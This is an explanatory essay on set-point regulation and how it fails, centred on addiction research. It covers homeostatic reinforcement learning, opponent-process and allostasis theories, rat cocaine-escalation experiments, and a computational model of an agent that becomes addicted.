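# Addiction, overeating and chronic stress as failures of set-point regulation, and what they imply for artificial agents

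## What is a set point, and in what ways can its regulation fail?

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar, near preferred levels while conditions outside change. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in the 1920s. About fifty years earlier, Claude Bernard in France had argued that complex animals can live independently only because the fluid around their cells stays fairly constant. Since the 1960s, physiologists have mostly explained that constancy with a model borrowed from engineering, in which the body detects a departure from a target level, called the set point, and acts to reverse it.

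Some common conditions don't fit this picture well. People with a drug addiction keep taking the drug while their health declines, many people in rich countries put on weight year after year, and prolonged stress can leave blood pressure persistently high. All three look like failures of regulation, but researchers disagree about which part failed and, for body fat, about whether a set point existed at all. Judging these claims requires a fairly exact account of the parts of a regulating system.

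### The feedback loop

The usual example is a house thermostat. The occupant turns the dial to 20 °C. A thermometer measures the air temperature, and a circuit subtracts the reading from 20. The difference, called the error, determines whether the furnace runs. If someone opens a door in winter and the air cools to 17 °C, the error rises to 3 °C and the furnace turns on. The error shrinks as the room warms, and the furnace stops when the error reaches zero. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the change that triggered it.

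*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) lists five parts that a homeostatic system must have: a sensor, a set point, an error detector that compares the two, a controller that turns the error into instructions, and effectors that carry them out. The quantity the system holds steady is called the regulated variable. For human body temperature, the sensors are in the skin and in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that also serves as the control centre. The effectors are the skin's blood vessels and sweat glands, and the skeletal muscles. When the body's core cools below about 37 °C, the vessels in the skin narrow and the muscles shiver; when it warms, the vessels widen and the sweat glands secrete more. The control signals to these effectors are always present and vary in strength with the error, whereas a simple furnace is either fully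 on or fully off.

A loop also changes many quantities that it does not regulate. Heart rate changes to help regulate blood pressure, but the body has no sensor for heart rate itself, so Modell and colleagues class heart rate as a controlled variable and blood pressure as a regulated one. Ramsay and Woods (2014) argue in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* that the body more likely regulates body fat, or something that closely follows it, than food intake, and that eating is one of the effectors. Behaviour can be an effector for temperature too. *Physiological and Behavioral Mechanisms of Thermoregulation in Mammals* gives the example of rats in a cold cage, which learn to press a button that turns on a heat lamp. Warmth is a reward for them, much as food is for a hungry animal.

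### Set points, settling points and allostasis

A thermostat's set point is visible on its dial. In the body, Modell and colleagues acknowledge, physiologists in most cases do not know which cells or molecules generate the reference signal, so they infer a set point because the system behaves as though it had one.

That inference can go wrong, because a level can be stable without any target. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) compares body fat to the water in a lake. Rain feeds the lake, and the deeper the water at the outlet, the faster it runs out. If rainfall increases, the level rises until outflow equals inflow again, then stays there. This stable level is called a settling point. The paper gives the example of a 70 kg person who eats and burns 12 megajoules (MJ) a day, then cuts intake to 9 MJ. The person loses tissue,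 a smaller body burns less, and the weight loss ends once expenditure has fallen to 9 MJ. If the person goes back to eating 12 MJ, weight rises until expenditure matches intake again, at the old weight. An observer could conclude that the body had regulated its weight toward a target, although no signal from the fat stores had changed how much the person ate.

Even body temperature, the textbook example of a set point, may not have one. In the 1970s Carlisle and Ingram warmed an animal's spinal cord while cooling its hypothalamus, or the reverse, and found that heating and cooling responses ran at the same time. A single controller with a single target should never do that. Evelyn Satinoff concluded in 1978 that each pairing of sensor and effector must have its own controller. Ramsay and Woods likewise argue that many separate loops, each with its own threshold, act on the same body, and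 that its temperature settles where their effects balance. On this account, 37 °C is the result of that balance and isn't stored anywhere as a target. But the loops still detect changes and respond to them, so body temperature is regulated in a sense that a lake's depth is not.

Homeostasis, in its narrow sense, corrects deviations and returns a regulated variable towards its set point. Allostasis changes the set point itself in anticipation of demand. For example, blood pressure rises and stays high in surroundings that a person has learned to find threatening. Physiologists have argued over whether the concept of allostasis was needed. Ramsay and Woods point out that neither Bernard nor Cannon thought regulated levels were rigid, and that models with adjustable set points existed well before the word "allostasis".

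### Drive and reward

An animal does not need to learn to shiver, but it does need to learn how to find food. A feedback loop that triggers eating contains no information about where food is or how to get it. Reinforcement learning theory describes how an agent learns, by trial and error, to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, but it does not explain where the reward comes from. A video game awards points, but Juechems and Summerfield observe in *Where does value come from?* that nothing in a natural environment does. The animal has to work out for itself what an apple is worth, which depends on whether it is hungry.

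Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, join the two theories with a pair of definitions. The first is drive, a number that measures how far the regulated variables are from their set points. In the general form one raises each variable's deviation to a power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. With a single variable h, a set point h\* and n equal to twice m, this reduces to the squared distance:

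D(t) = (h\* − h(t))²

Reward is then the reduction of drive from one moment to the next:

r = D(t) − D(t+1)

Suppose a meal raises an animal's energy level by 2 units. If the animal starts 4 units below its set point, the meal brings it to 2 units below, drive falls from 16 to 4, and the reward is 16 − 4 = 12. If the animal starts at its set point, the same meal takes it 2 units above, drive rises from 0 to 4, and the reward is 0 − 4 = −4.

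| Energy level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the set point | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 below | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 below | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |

So the food's value rises with hunger and turns negative when the animal is full. The squared form also makes the animal cautious. From 4 units below, a guaranteed meal of 2 units earns a reward of 12, while an even gamble between nothing and a meal of 4 units earns 0 or 16, an average of 8. When there are several variables and m is greater than 1, a large deviation in one reduces the reward for correcting another. Keramati and Gutkin relate this to the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

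They add that a settling-point system can also be given a drive function, with its minimum at the level where the flows balance. The mathematics therefore can't settle the dispute about stored targets. This is convenient, but it hides a difference that matters when regulation fails, because a settling-point system such as a lake has no sensor that could be fooled.

### What Keramati and Gutkin proved

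An animal that chases reward and an animal that keeps its body stable might seem to be doing different things. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, under their definition of reward, the two aims pick out the same behaviour, provided that the animal discounts the future. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. For any path that ends at the set point, the discounted rewards add up to

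total reward = D(0) − (1 − γ) × total drive

where D(0) is the drive at the start and the total drive is the sum of the drives after each step, discounted in the same way. Nothing the animal does can change D(0), and 1 − γ is positive. The path with the most reward is therefore the path with the least accumulated deviation.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an animal is 4 units below its set point, so it needs two meals of 2 units each. If it starts eating immediately and has one meal right after the other, it earns a total reward of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. If it waits a step before it starts, it earns 14.04. Without discounting (γ = 1), the term for accumulated drive disappears, and the total depends only on where the animal starts and ends. Both schedules then earn 16. The animal would also earn 16 if it first starved until it was 10 units below the set point and then ate its way back, because it would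 lose 84 on the way down and gain 100 on the way up. An agent that gave equal weight to all times would have no reason to avoid this detour, even if it risked the agent's life. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra and follows from how they defined reward. It shows what a learner with this reward would do, but not whether any brain computes that reward. They also say that the theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable, which excludes company and novelty. Another limitation of the original model was that an agent that reached its set point could stay there forever by doing nothing. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the internal state drift by itself, as a body's must because it burns fuel, and found that the equivalence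 still holds in continuous time.

Because the learner minimises deviation over time, it can act before any deviation occurs. Mansfield and Cunningham showed in 1980 that rats also do this. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature. They injected rats with it daily, each time after a distinctive signal, and over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to heat themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner learns the same response, because heating early keeps the total deviation small as long as the alcohol does arrive.

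The equivalence between seeking reward and staying stable also requires the animal's estimate of what food will do to its body to be right on average. Food is rewarding at once but takes time to digest, so the reward must rest on such an estimate, which Keramati and Gutkin suppose comes from taste and smell. In a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight into the stomach. Yet the total amount of water they received, by either route, determined when they stopped. The animals therefore learned from the estimate, while the water itself satisfied their thirst.

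### Four places where regulation can fail

This kind of regulation can fail in four ways. The sensor can give a false reading, the set point can move, another motive can override the correction, or the correction itself can do damage.

A false reading is the simplest failure to work through. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and its thermometer reads one degree high. The furnace stops when the thermometer reads 20, but the air is at 19. The reading matches the setting, so nothing in the control loop detects a fault. If someone opens a window, the furnace brings the room back to 19 and holds it there as firmly as it would have held 20. A more powerful furnace would reach 19 sooner, but it would still stop there.

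Something similar can happen in a living animal. *Parabrachial opioidergic projections to preoptic hypothalamus mediate behavioral and physiological thermal defenses* describes an experiment that used light to stimulate nerve fibres carrying temperature signals to the hypothalamus of mice. Within two minutes the animals' tails had warmed by about 4 °C, because the blood vessels had opened and were shedding heat. After fifteen minutes the temperature of the eye, which closely tracks core temperature, had fallen from 36.9 to 32.8 °C, even though the mice had not been hot to begin with. These temperatures alone don't show whether the hypothalamus received a false report of warmth or something closer to a command to cool. A reading can also be erratic without being biased in one direction. Speakman and colleagues imagine a thermostat whose sensor someone keeps dousing with hot and cold water,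 and suggest that hormones signalling the size of the fat stores may be similarly erratic, since they also respond to recent meals.

When the set point moves, the sensor and effectors can all work properly and still hold the variable at an unusual level, as in fever. Two people may both have a temperature of 39 °C, one because of a hot room and the other because of an infection. The person in the hot room flushes and sweats to lose heat, while the person whose fever is still rising shivers and reaches for a blanket to warm up. The physiologist Christopher Gordon calls the first change forced and the second regulated. They can be distinguished by the direction in which the effectors push, but not by temperature alone. A moved set point is a failure when the new level harms the animal and the loop keeps defending it. It is not always a failure, since fever is part of the response to infection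 and some species raise their defended level of fat before they migrate or hibernate.

Another motive can win even when the reading and the set point are both right. Ramsay and Woods describe an animal that is dehydrated and overheated at once. To save water it does not sweat or pant, and its temperature climbs. Here one regulated need has overruled another, perhaps sensibly. The competing motive may also have no regulated variable behind it. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a bonus T for pleasantness to the reward:

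r = D(t) − D(t+1) + T

In the earlier example, the meal at the set point earned −4. With a bonus of 5 it earns +1, so the animal eats even though it needs no food.

Finally, a correction can succeed and still cause harm. Arteries thicken after years of high blood pressure, even if the pressure suited each day's demands. Physiologists call the accumulated wear allostatic load. Corrections can also disturb other variables. A meal restores energy, but it raises blood glucose and body temperature, and an animal that can predict the meal starts to counter those effects before it eats.

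These are categories for analysis, and a real case may fit several of them. With squared drive, different failures can produce exactly the same behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin show that a bonus T on a meal of size K changes behaviour in the same way as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as a sensor that reads the energy level too low by that amount. For the meal of 2 units, a bonus of 4 is equivalent to a set point one unit higher. Watching the animal eat only that food would not show whether it had a faulty sensor, a displaced set point or a taste for the food. Offering it plain food would remove the bonus, so an animal with only a taste for the original food would stop overeating, while one with a displaced set point or a faulty sensor would continue. Telling those two apart would require examining the sensor.

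In 1961 Kjell Johansen exposed armadillos to air at −5 °C, and they shivered so hard that their temperature rose as much as 3 °C above its usual level. In later experiments their temperature stayed high through three hours of cold. James Mercer and Harold Hammel considered whether the cold had raised the animals' set point. Ramsay and Woods think it more likely that sensors near the skin kept driving heat production after the core had warmed. Under either explanation, the armadillo uses far more energy than it needs to stay warm.

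Some researchers propose giving artificial agents set-point goals. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) argue in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that an agent could learn to meet several needs at once from its own internal state, without an external reward. Because the reward turns negative beyond the set point, the agent would also have a reason to stop. Such an agent would still depend on a sensor, a target and a means of correction, so the ways regulation fails in animals are relevant to whether the design is safe.

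## Does repeated drug use move the baseline of the reward system?

According to one influential theory of addiction, repeated drug use moves the set point of the brain's reward system, much as a fever moves the set point for body temperature, but for much longer than a few days. The reward system is the network of cells that leads an animal to repeat whatever brought it food, sex or a drug. In this theory, the regulated variable is roughly mood. A drug raises mood, and the brain counteracts the rise. After enough repetitions, the brain's response outlasts the drug, so the user feels bad without the drug and takes it to feel normal. Psychologists proposed the first version of the theory in the 1970s as an account of emotion in general, and neuroscientists later tied it to particular chemicals in the brain.

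### The opponent process

Solomon and Corbit observed in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974) that strong emotions tend to follow the same course. The feeling peaks soon after its cause appears, then weakens to a steady level while the cause remains. When the cause goes away, an opposite feeling follows until the person returns to normal.

Their best-measured example came from experiments in which Russell Church and colleagues gave dogs ten-second electric shocks. During the first few shocks, some dogs' heart rates rose by 150 beats per minute. Within five seconds of the end of a shock, the rate fell below its resting level, often by 20 to 30 beats, and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shock hardly raised the heart rate, but the drop afterwards was deeper, sometimes more than 50 beats, and recovery took two to five minutes. The dogs' behaviour changed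 in the same way. At first they screeched during the shocks and crept about warily when released. Later they only whined during the shocks, and when released they raced around and jumped up on people.

With opiates, the pleasure comes first. A new user feels a rush and then a milder euphoria, followed by discomfort and craving. After several weeks of repeated doses, the rush is gone and the drug makes the user feel about normal, while withdrawal is severe and may last for months.

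Solomon and Corbit explained all this with two processes. The a-process is the direct reaction to the stimulus. It starts quickly, stops when the stimulus stops, and changes little with repetition. It also sets off the b-process, which has the opposite emotional sign and starts, builds up and fades slowly. The person's feeling at any moment is the a-process minus the b-process. Each use strengthens the b-process, so that it starts sooner, grows larger and lasts longer. A long period without use weakens it again.

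Suppose a drug produces an a-process of strength 10. On the first occasion, the opposing b-process climbs from 0 to 4 while the drug acts, so the user's mood starts at +10, settles at +6 and drops to −4 when the drug wears off. After many doses, the b-process climbs quickly to 9. The same dose now leaves the user at only +1, which is tolerance, and the drop afterwards goes to −9, which is withdrawal. A larger dose brings back some of the pleasure by raising the a-process, but it also strengthens the b-process. To explain why withdrawal leads to more drug use, Solomon and Corbit assumed that the quickest way to end the unpleasant state is to take the drug that caused it. They admitted they didn't know why.

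None of this requires the user to learn anything. Someone who repeatedly received morphine without knowing it would still suffer when the doses stopped. But learning can make matters worse. Solomon and Corbit expected two kinds of learned cue to cause craving. A syringe, which normally comes just before the drug, would arouse a faint a-process and then the b-process that follows it. Empty pockets or a jail cell, which the user associates with having no drug, would arouse the b-process directly.

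On this account, addiction is the ordinary working of a system that keeps emotion near neutral. Whether a pleasure is addictive depends mainly on how long its b-process lasts. A laboratory dog that has eaten a single M&M stares tensely at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then loses interest, because its craving fades if it gets no other sweet. However, Solomon and Corbit had no rule for predicting which pleasures would have a strong b-process. They thought marijuana might have none. Without such a rule, the theory could fit almost any pattern of withdrawal after the fact, so it needed a way to measure the b-process independently.

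### From a slow recovery to a lower baseline

In the original theory, mood eventually returns to where it started, although Solomon and Corbit wondered whether it ever fully does after heavy opiate use. The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal built a new theory around that doubt. In *Drug Abuse* (1997), they described addiction as a progressive loss of regulation in the reward system, and in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (2001), they worked out the mechanism in more detail. If doses come close together, the b-process has not finished fading when the next one arrives, so each dose begins from a lower mood than the last.

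Suppose each dose adds 4 to the b-process, and half of the total fades before the next dose. The user's mood is −2 just before the second dose, −3 before the third and −3.5 before the fourth, and it approaches −4 with further doses. If the user waits twice as long between doses, only a quarter of the total remains, and mood before each dose sinks no lower than about −1.3. In the theory, this is why frequent use of a drug can lead to addiction while occasional use need not.

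Koob and Le Moal call the result of repeated drug use an allostatic state, a lasting deviation of a regulatory system from its normal operating level. The process that produces it is hedonic allostasis. The reward system appears stable only because the brain has changed how it works to cope with the drug.

In the example above, mood stops falling at −4 because each dose then adds as much to the b-process as fades between doses. That makes −4 a settling point, like the level of a lake, and mood would climb back to zero within a few dosing intervals once the user stopped. Koob and Le Moal claim something stronger, a "chronic deviation of reward set point", but their diagrams don't show this distinction. If they are right, the change should last well after the drug and its immediate after-effects have gone, and the animal should defend the new level.

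In 1997 Koob and Le Moal described a decrease in the hedonic set point, and in 2001 they described an increase in the reward set point. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the mood the user falls back to and the second to the amount of reward the user needs to feel normal. But these are different measurements, so it matters which one is supposed to have moved. Most of the animal evidence concerns the second.

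### What could push the baseline down

Researchers have proposed two kinds of change. In a within-system change, the cells that respond to the drug adapt to it. The main candidates are midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the nucleus accumbens, a region near the front of the brain that is important for motivation. Cocaine makes dopamine build up by blocking its reabsorption. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013) reviews recordings in which these neurons were less active than normal in rats in withdrawal from alcohol or morphine.

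In a between-system change, the brain recruits other circuits to oppose the drug. One of these uses corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a small protein that starts the hormonal response to stress. CRF from the hypothalamus prompts the pituitary gland to release a second hormone, which makes the adrenal glands release stress hormones called glucocorticoids. CRF also acts in the extended amygdala, a group of connected regions involved in fear and distress. Glucocorticoids reduce CRF production in the hypothalamus, which limits further glucocorticoid release, but increase it in the central part of the amygdala. Koob and Le Moal suggest that repeated drug use, which raises glucocorticoids, can keep the emotional side of the stress response active in this way.

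The other circuit uses dynorphin, an opioid made by the brain that, unlike heroin, produces unpleasant feelings. When dopamine rises in the nucleus accumbens, cells there make more dynorphin, which reduces dopamine release. This negative feedback would be harmless if it stopped when the drug wore off, but Koob proposes that it continues after heavy use, leaving the user with too little dopamine and too much dynorphin.

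### How to measure a rat's threshold for reward

Rats can't report their mood, so researchers usually rely on a method that dates from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work to receive weak electrical pulses through an electrode in certain parts of the brain. The most sensitive sites lie along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that links the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and nearby regions.

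The reward threshold is the weakest current that a rat will work for. In the procedure Koob's laboratory used, each trial starts with a free pulse, and the rat gets a second pulse of the same strength if it turns a wheel within a few seconds. The experimenter lowers the current in steps until the rat stops responding, raises it until the rat starts again, and averages the currents at these turning points. The result depends on whether the rat responds, not how fast, so a drug that only makes the rat sluggish or restless should affect it less than it would affect a measure of speed. Researchers who separate wanting a reward from liking it would hesitate to read the threshold as a measure of pleasure, because it is based on what the rat will work for.

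All drugs of abuse lower the threshold while they are acting, so an animal will work for a weaker current. Withdrawal raises the threshold. Koob and Le Moal report this rise in rats that had injected themselves with cocaine, rats that had breathed alcohol vapour, and rats that had been implanted with morphine pellets and then given naloxone, which blocks opioids and brings on withdrawal at once. The rise lasted up to 96 hours, and in some later experiments up to a week. It can begin after a single exposure. Koob describes rats whose thresholds rose when they received naloxone after one injection of morphine, and rose further each time the experimenters repeated the sequence, as a b-process that strengthens with use should.

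### The escalation experiments

Until 1998, researchers who studied cocaine in rats usually gave them access for three hours a day or less, because the animals then took a steady amount and the results were easy to compare. Serge Ahmed and Koob tried longer sessions. They took rats that had learned to inject themselves through a catheter by pressing a lever, and gave twelve of them access to cocaine for one hour a day and another twelve for six. Over 22 sessions, the one-hour rats' intake stayed flat, while the six-hour rats' intake was significantly higher by the fifth session and kept rising.

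A year later, *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* reported an experiment that varied the dose in each injection from 31.25 to 250 micrograms. Both groups compensated by taking more injections when each one was weak and fewer when each was strong, so their total intake stayed roughly constant. The rats that had escalated held it at nearly twice the level of the others. When the experimenters cut the escalated rats' access back to one hour a day, their intake fell very slowly and was still raised after two months.

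The rats defended a higher level of intake long after any ordinary withdrawal, which is close to what a moved set point requires. But this doesn't prove that the set point moved, because a rat would also take twice as much cocaine at every dose if its set point were unchanged and each unit of the drug had only half its former effect. Keramati and Gutkin found the same ambiguity between a displaced set point and a faulty sensor.

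In 2002 Ahmed and colleagues examined the reward system more directly. They fitted rats with a catheter for cocaine and an electrode for self-stimulation, then measured reward thresholds about 3 hours after each session and again at 17 to 22 hours, shortly before the next one. Thresholds did not progressively rise in rats with one hour of access or in rats that received no cocaine. In rats with six hours of access, the threshold was still raised when the next session began, and it rose further from day to day. The rise came before the increase in cocaine intake and was closely correlated with it. Other experiments found the same pattern with six hours of daily access to methamphetamine and 23 hours of access to heroin.

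These results match the sinking baseline that Koob and Le Moal drew a year earlier. The order of events also makes it less likely that the raised threshold was only a result of the extra cocaine. The six-hour sessions may still have caused both changes separately, which could be tested by reversing one change and seeing whether the other also reverses.

*Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use* (Oxford University Press) describes a 2014 study by Ingo Willuhn and colleagues, who measured brief bursts of dopamine release in rats with long access to cocaine. The bursts shrank as the rats took more cocaine. When the researchers gave them L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, the escalation reversed. These results are hard to explain if the rats took more cocaine simply because it had become more rewarding.

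Drugs that block CRF had similar effects. In the experiments Koob reviews, they returned reward thresholds to normal in rats withdrawing from nicotine or alcohol. One CRF blocker reduced lever-pressing for alcohol in dependent rats but not in other rats, which suggests that it counteracted a change caused by dependence. The cocaine results were less clear, because the same compound also lowered intake in rats with only an hour's access. Blocking the dynorphin receptor made rats with long access less willing to work for cocaine.

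One weakness in this evidence is the six-hour session. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that most people take cocaine in shorter binges with pauses between them, rather than continuously for six hours every day. Rats on a schedule of binges and pauses show more addiction-like behaviour than rats with six-hour access. The six-hour procedure gives the theory its best support, but it may not be the closest model of human addiction.

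### Relapse after withdrawal has passed

Many people who get through withdrawal start taking the drug again months or years later. Robinson and Berridge argue that escaping distress is not the main reason people take drugs, since relieving the distress often does not end the addiction. They attribute its persistence to a lasting increase in the motivational pull of drugs and drug cues.

Solomon and Corbit anticipated part of this problem. They noted that as the b-process weakens during abstinence, a minus b grows and the drug becomes more pleasurable again. Someone who has nearly recovered therefore has less reason to take the drug for relief but more reason to take it for enjoyment. They also suggested that a former user might mistake unrelated distress, such as grief or anxiety, for craving and respond by taking the drug.

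Koob replies that after the acute symptoms of withdrawal pass, the reward system remains underactive and the stress systems remain easily aroused, a condition he calls protracted abstinence. Rats that had been dependent on alcohol still drank more than normal two weeks after acute withdrawal, and a CRF blocker reduced their drinking. Kaplan and Thompson (2023), in *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence*, apply the idea to opioids. They distinguish reward craving, which makes it hard to stop once one has started, from relief craving, which makes it hard not to start again, and they connect relief craving to lasting changes in the extended amygdala.

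In rats, drinking stayed raised for two weeks and cocaine intake for two months, so some effect of the drugs persists. But reward thresholds stayed raised for only about a week, so the evidence for a low baseline ends well before the period in which many people relapse. Koob and Le Moal's original 1997 account also allowed for a second cause, sensitisation, which is an increase in a drug's effect with repeated use. They gave it only a small part in keeping an addiction going but a larger one in triggering relapse.

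### Addiction without severe withdrawal

Cocaine is addictive, yet stopping it causes few of the physical symptoms that follow heavy use of alcohol or heroin. Koob and Le Moal argue for looking instead at emotional withdrawal, which the major drugs have in common and which involves anxiety, irritability and low mood. Their evidence for it is the raised thresholds in rats after cocaine.

Some evidence from people is hard to reconcile with that answer. Robinson and Berridge cite a study that followed cocaine users for 28 days after they stopped. The investigators described the symptoms as modest and fairly short-lived, and found no lasting disturbance of mood or biology. Robinson and Berridge also cite evidence that some people with alcohol use disorder still enjoy drinking and drink heavily without marked distress or withdrawal. Koob and Le Moal had written that users might not easily be able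 to describe the need created by repeated drug use. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test against users' own reports, which are the easiest evidence to collect in human studies, since no one measures reward thresholds in cocaine users with implanted electrodes.

Brain imaging offers a more direct test, but its results are mixed. Some studies find fewer dopamine D2 receptors in people with addictions, which Koob takes as a sign of an underactive reward system. Robinson and Berridge reply that other studies find no reduction, and that heavy drug use may have caused the reduction where it does occur. They add that the same people often show unusually strong brain responses to pictures or other reminders of the drug. Users also don't expect to get drugs in a laboratory scanner, which can suppress the dopamine response researchers are trying to measure.

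### Trials of drugs that block the stress systems

Solomon and Corbit foresaw a treatment that would suppress the b-process. The patient would still enjoy the drug but would no longer suffer without it, and might become "a casual user rather than a driven addict". They also warned that a medicine that relieved craving by producing a feeling like the original drug's could itself become addictive. CRF blockers should avoid this danger, because they act on the distress and are not meant to give pleasure.

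Two trials in people with alcohol dependence found no such benefit. In 2015, Laura Kwako and colleagues reported that pexacerfont, which blocks the main CRF receptor, did not reduce craving in anxious patients who had recently stopped drinking. In 2016, Melanie Schwandt and colleagues reported similar results for another CRF blocker, verucerfont, in 39 anxious women with alcohol dependence. The drug reduced stress hormone release in a standard test, so it was active in the body, but it did not change craving. Both trials were short and took place in hospital, so they measured craving, not whether patients went back to drinking.

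The failures count against the idea that CRF alone keeps the baseline low in people. They don't rule out a lowered baseline that depends on dopamine, dynorphin or several systems together. They also don't clearly favour Koob's critics. Robinson and Berridge doubt that CRF always signals distress, because pleasant food also releases it in the amygdala and because rats will seek out stimulation of CRF signals in some regions. Rats in earlier experiments avoided places where they had received CRF, but the experimenters had injected it into the brain's fluid-filled spaces, from which it can spread widely. Even if CRF can increase the desire for a drug without causing distress, a CRF blocker should have reduced craving.

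## Can a learner that only seeks to meet its needs become addicted?

In simulations, an agent whose only reward is getting closer to its set point can become addicted to cocaine. It takes more of the drug week after week, goes back to it soon after a session of electric shocks, and relapses after it has stopped. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) built this agent by adding cocaine to homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which reward is the reduction of drive. The agent keeps choosing the actions that best meet its need, but the drug makes that need grow. It becomes addicted without overvaluing cocaine or pressing a lever out of habit.

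Koob and Le Moal had already proposed, mostly in words and diagrams, that drugs raise the reward set point. Serge Ahmed, who had run the escalation experiments with Koob, worked on the 2017 model, so the team could compare its simulations with raw data from his rats.

### How the model works

The model has an internal variable, h, and a set point for it, h\*. Cocaine raises h quickly, and h falls again as the body clears the drug. Each dose also raises h\* slightly, by an amount that depends on the size of the dose, and h\* falls slowly during time without cocaine. In the simulations, h\* starts at 100 and can't go above 200. Without cocaine, h is zero, so the agent has a deficit before it has ever tried the drug.

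Before each choice, the agent uses what it has learned about the lever to predict how much cocaine each action will bring and how far that will reduce its drive. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's simplest case, a dose that raises h by K earns

r = (h\* − h)² − (h\* − h − K)²

If K is 20 and we ignore the small amount the body clears between quick doses, the first dose of a session cuts drive from 10,000 to 6,400 and earns a reward of 3,600. The fifth brings h to 100 and earns only 400, and a sixth would overshoot and earn −400. The agent should therefore take five doses quickly and then space out the rest. The simulated agent did this, taking its first few doses 20 seconds apart, the shortest interval the apparatus allowed. Real rats also start with a burst, which researchers call loading, and then press at a steady rate.

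Keramati and colleagues take the steady rate as evidence of planning. A learner that relied on habit would keep pressing after h had passed the set point, because pressing had been rewarded until then. Once it had learned that the drug was now unpleasant, it would stay away long after h had fallen. It would therefore alternate between bursts of pressing and long pauses, whereas rats keep a regular rhythm even after their intake has escalated. *Misdeed of the need* (Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin, 2017), a review of computational models, concludes that addiction changes an animal's needs, and through them its goals, but that the animal can still pursue goals. Human evidence gives this some support. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) reviews experiments in which people with severe dependence chose drugs more often than others did, but still took account of each reward's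 size, delay and required effort.

### Why intake escalates

The body clears cocaine roughly in proportion to how much of it is present. If it removes a fraction k of the drug per hour, an animal that wants to hold the level at h\* must replace what it loses:

hourly intake = k × h\*

Doubling the set point therefore doubles the intake. The calculation assumes that h rises and falls in step with the amount of drug in the body.

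The pharmacologists Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman, who had a simpler model of regulated intake, estimated that rats keep at least 2 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight in their bodies during a session. *Differential effects of acute and chronic antagonist and an irreversible antagonist treatment*, a study that uses their method, assumes that half of the cocaine in a rat disappears every 500 seconds, which makes k about 5 per hour. At that rate, holding a level of 2 mg/kg takes about 10 mg/kg an hour, and holding twice that level takes 20. The size of each injection hardly affects these totals, because a rat can get 10 mg/kg from ten injections of 1 mg/kg or twenty of 0.5 mg/kg. This is why escalated rats take more cocaine in total at every dose while still adjusting the number of injections to the dose.

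The set point rises over the weeks if some of each day's increase remains when the next session starts. Suppose it rises by 1.4 units for each hour of access and falls by 0.2 units for each hour without access, but never drops below 100.

| Daily access | Rise during the session | Possible fall before the next one | Net change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0 (full recovery) |
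| 3 hours | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 8.4 | 3.6 | +4.8 |
| 12 hours | 16.8 | 2.4 | +14.4 |

With six hours a day, the set point doubles in about three weeks. With one hour, it returns to 100 well before the next session. These invented rates are constant, whereas in the model each dose raises the set point. A higher set point takes more cocaine to reach, and the extra doses raise it further until it reaches the upper limit of 200.

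The critical duration was also three hours in the full simulation. This agrees with *Effects of dose and session duration on cocaine self-administration in rats* (Wee, Specio and Koob, 2007), which compared sessions of one, three, six and twelve hours. Intake escalated only in the longer sessions, and faster with longer access. The simulation also reproduced the results Ahmed and Koob got when they cut rats whose intake had escalated back to an hour a day. The set point fell slowly and was still above normal after five weeks of restricted access.

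The agent ends up worse off by its own measure. Soon after a session, h returns to zero, so for most of the day its squared drive is close to 10,000 before escalation and 40,000 after it. A planner that predicted this might take less cocaine, but the one Keramati and colleagues describe predicts a dose's effect on h and ignores its effect on h\*.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking reward keeps an animal stable, but they assumed a fixed set point. Yoshida and colleagues note that researchers can extend the framework to set points that the body adjusts, but the proof does not automatically carry over. If the agent measures each reward against its current set point, it never counts the extra drive from a rise in the set point against the drug. The agent can then choose correctly at each step and still move steadily away from the stability that its reward was meant to secure.

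### Shocks and relapse

Researchers often treat drug use that continues despite punishment as a sign of compulsion. Ahmed tested this by pairing cocaine with electric shocks during a single 45-minute session. Rats that had previously had one-hour access and rats that had had six-hour access both sharply cut their cocaine use. After he removed the shocks, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within one session, while the one-hour rats were still below theirs three sessions later.

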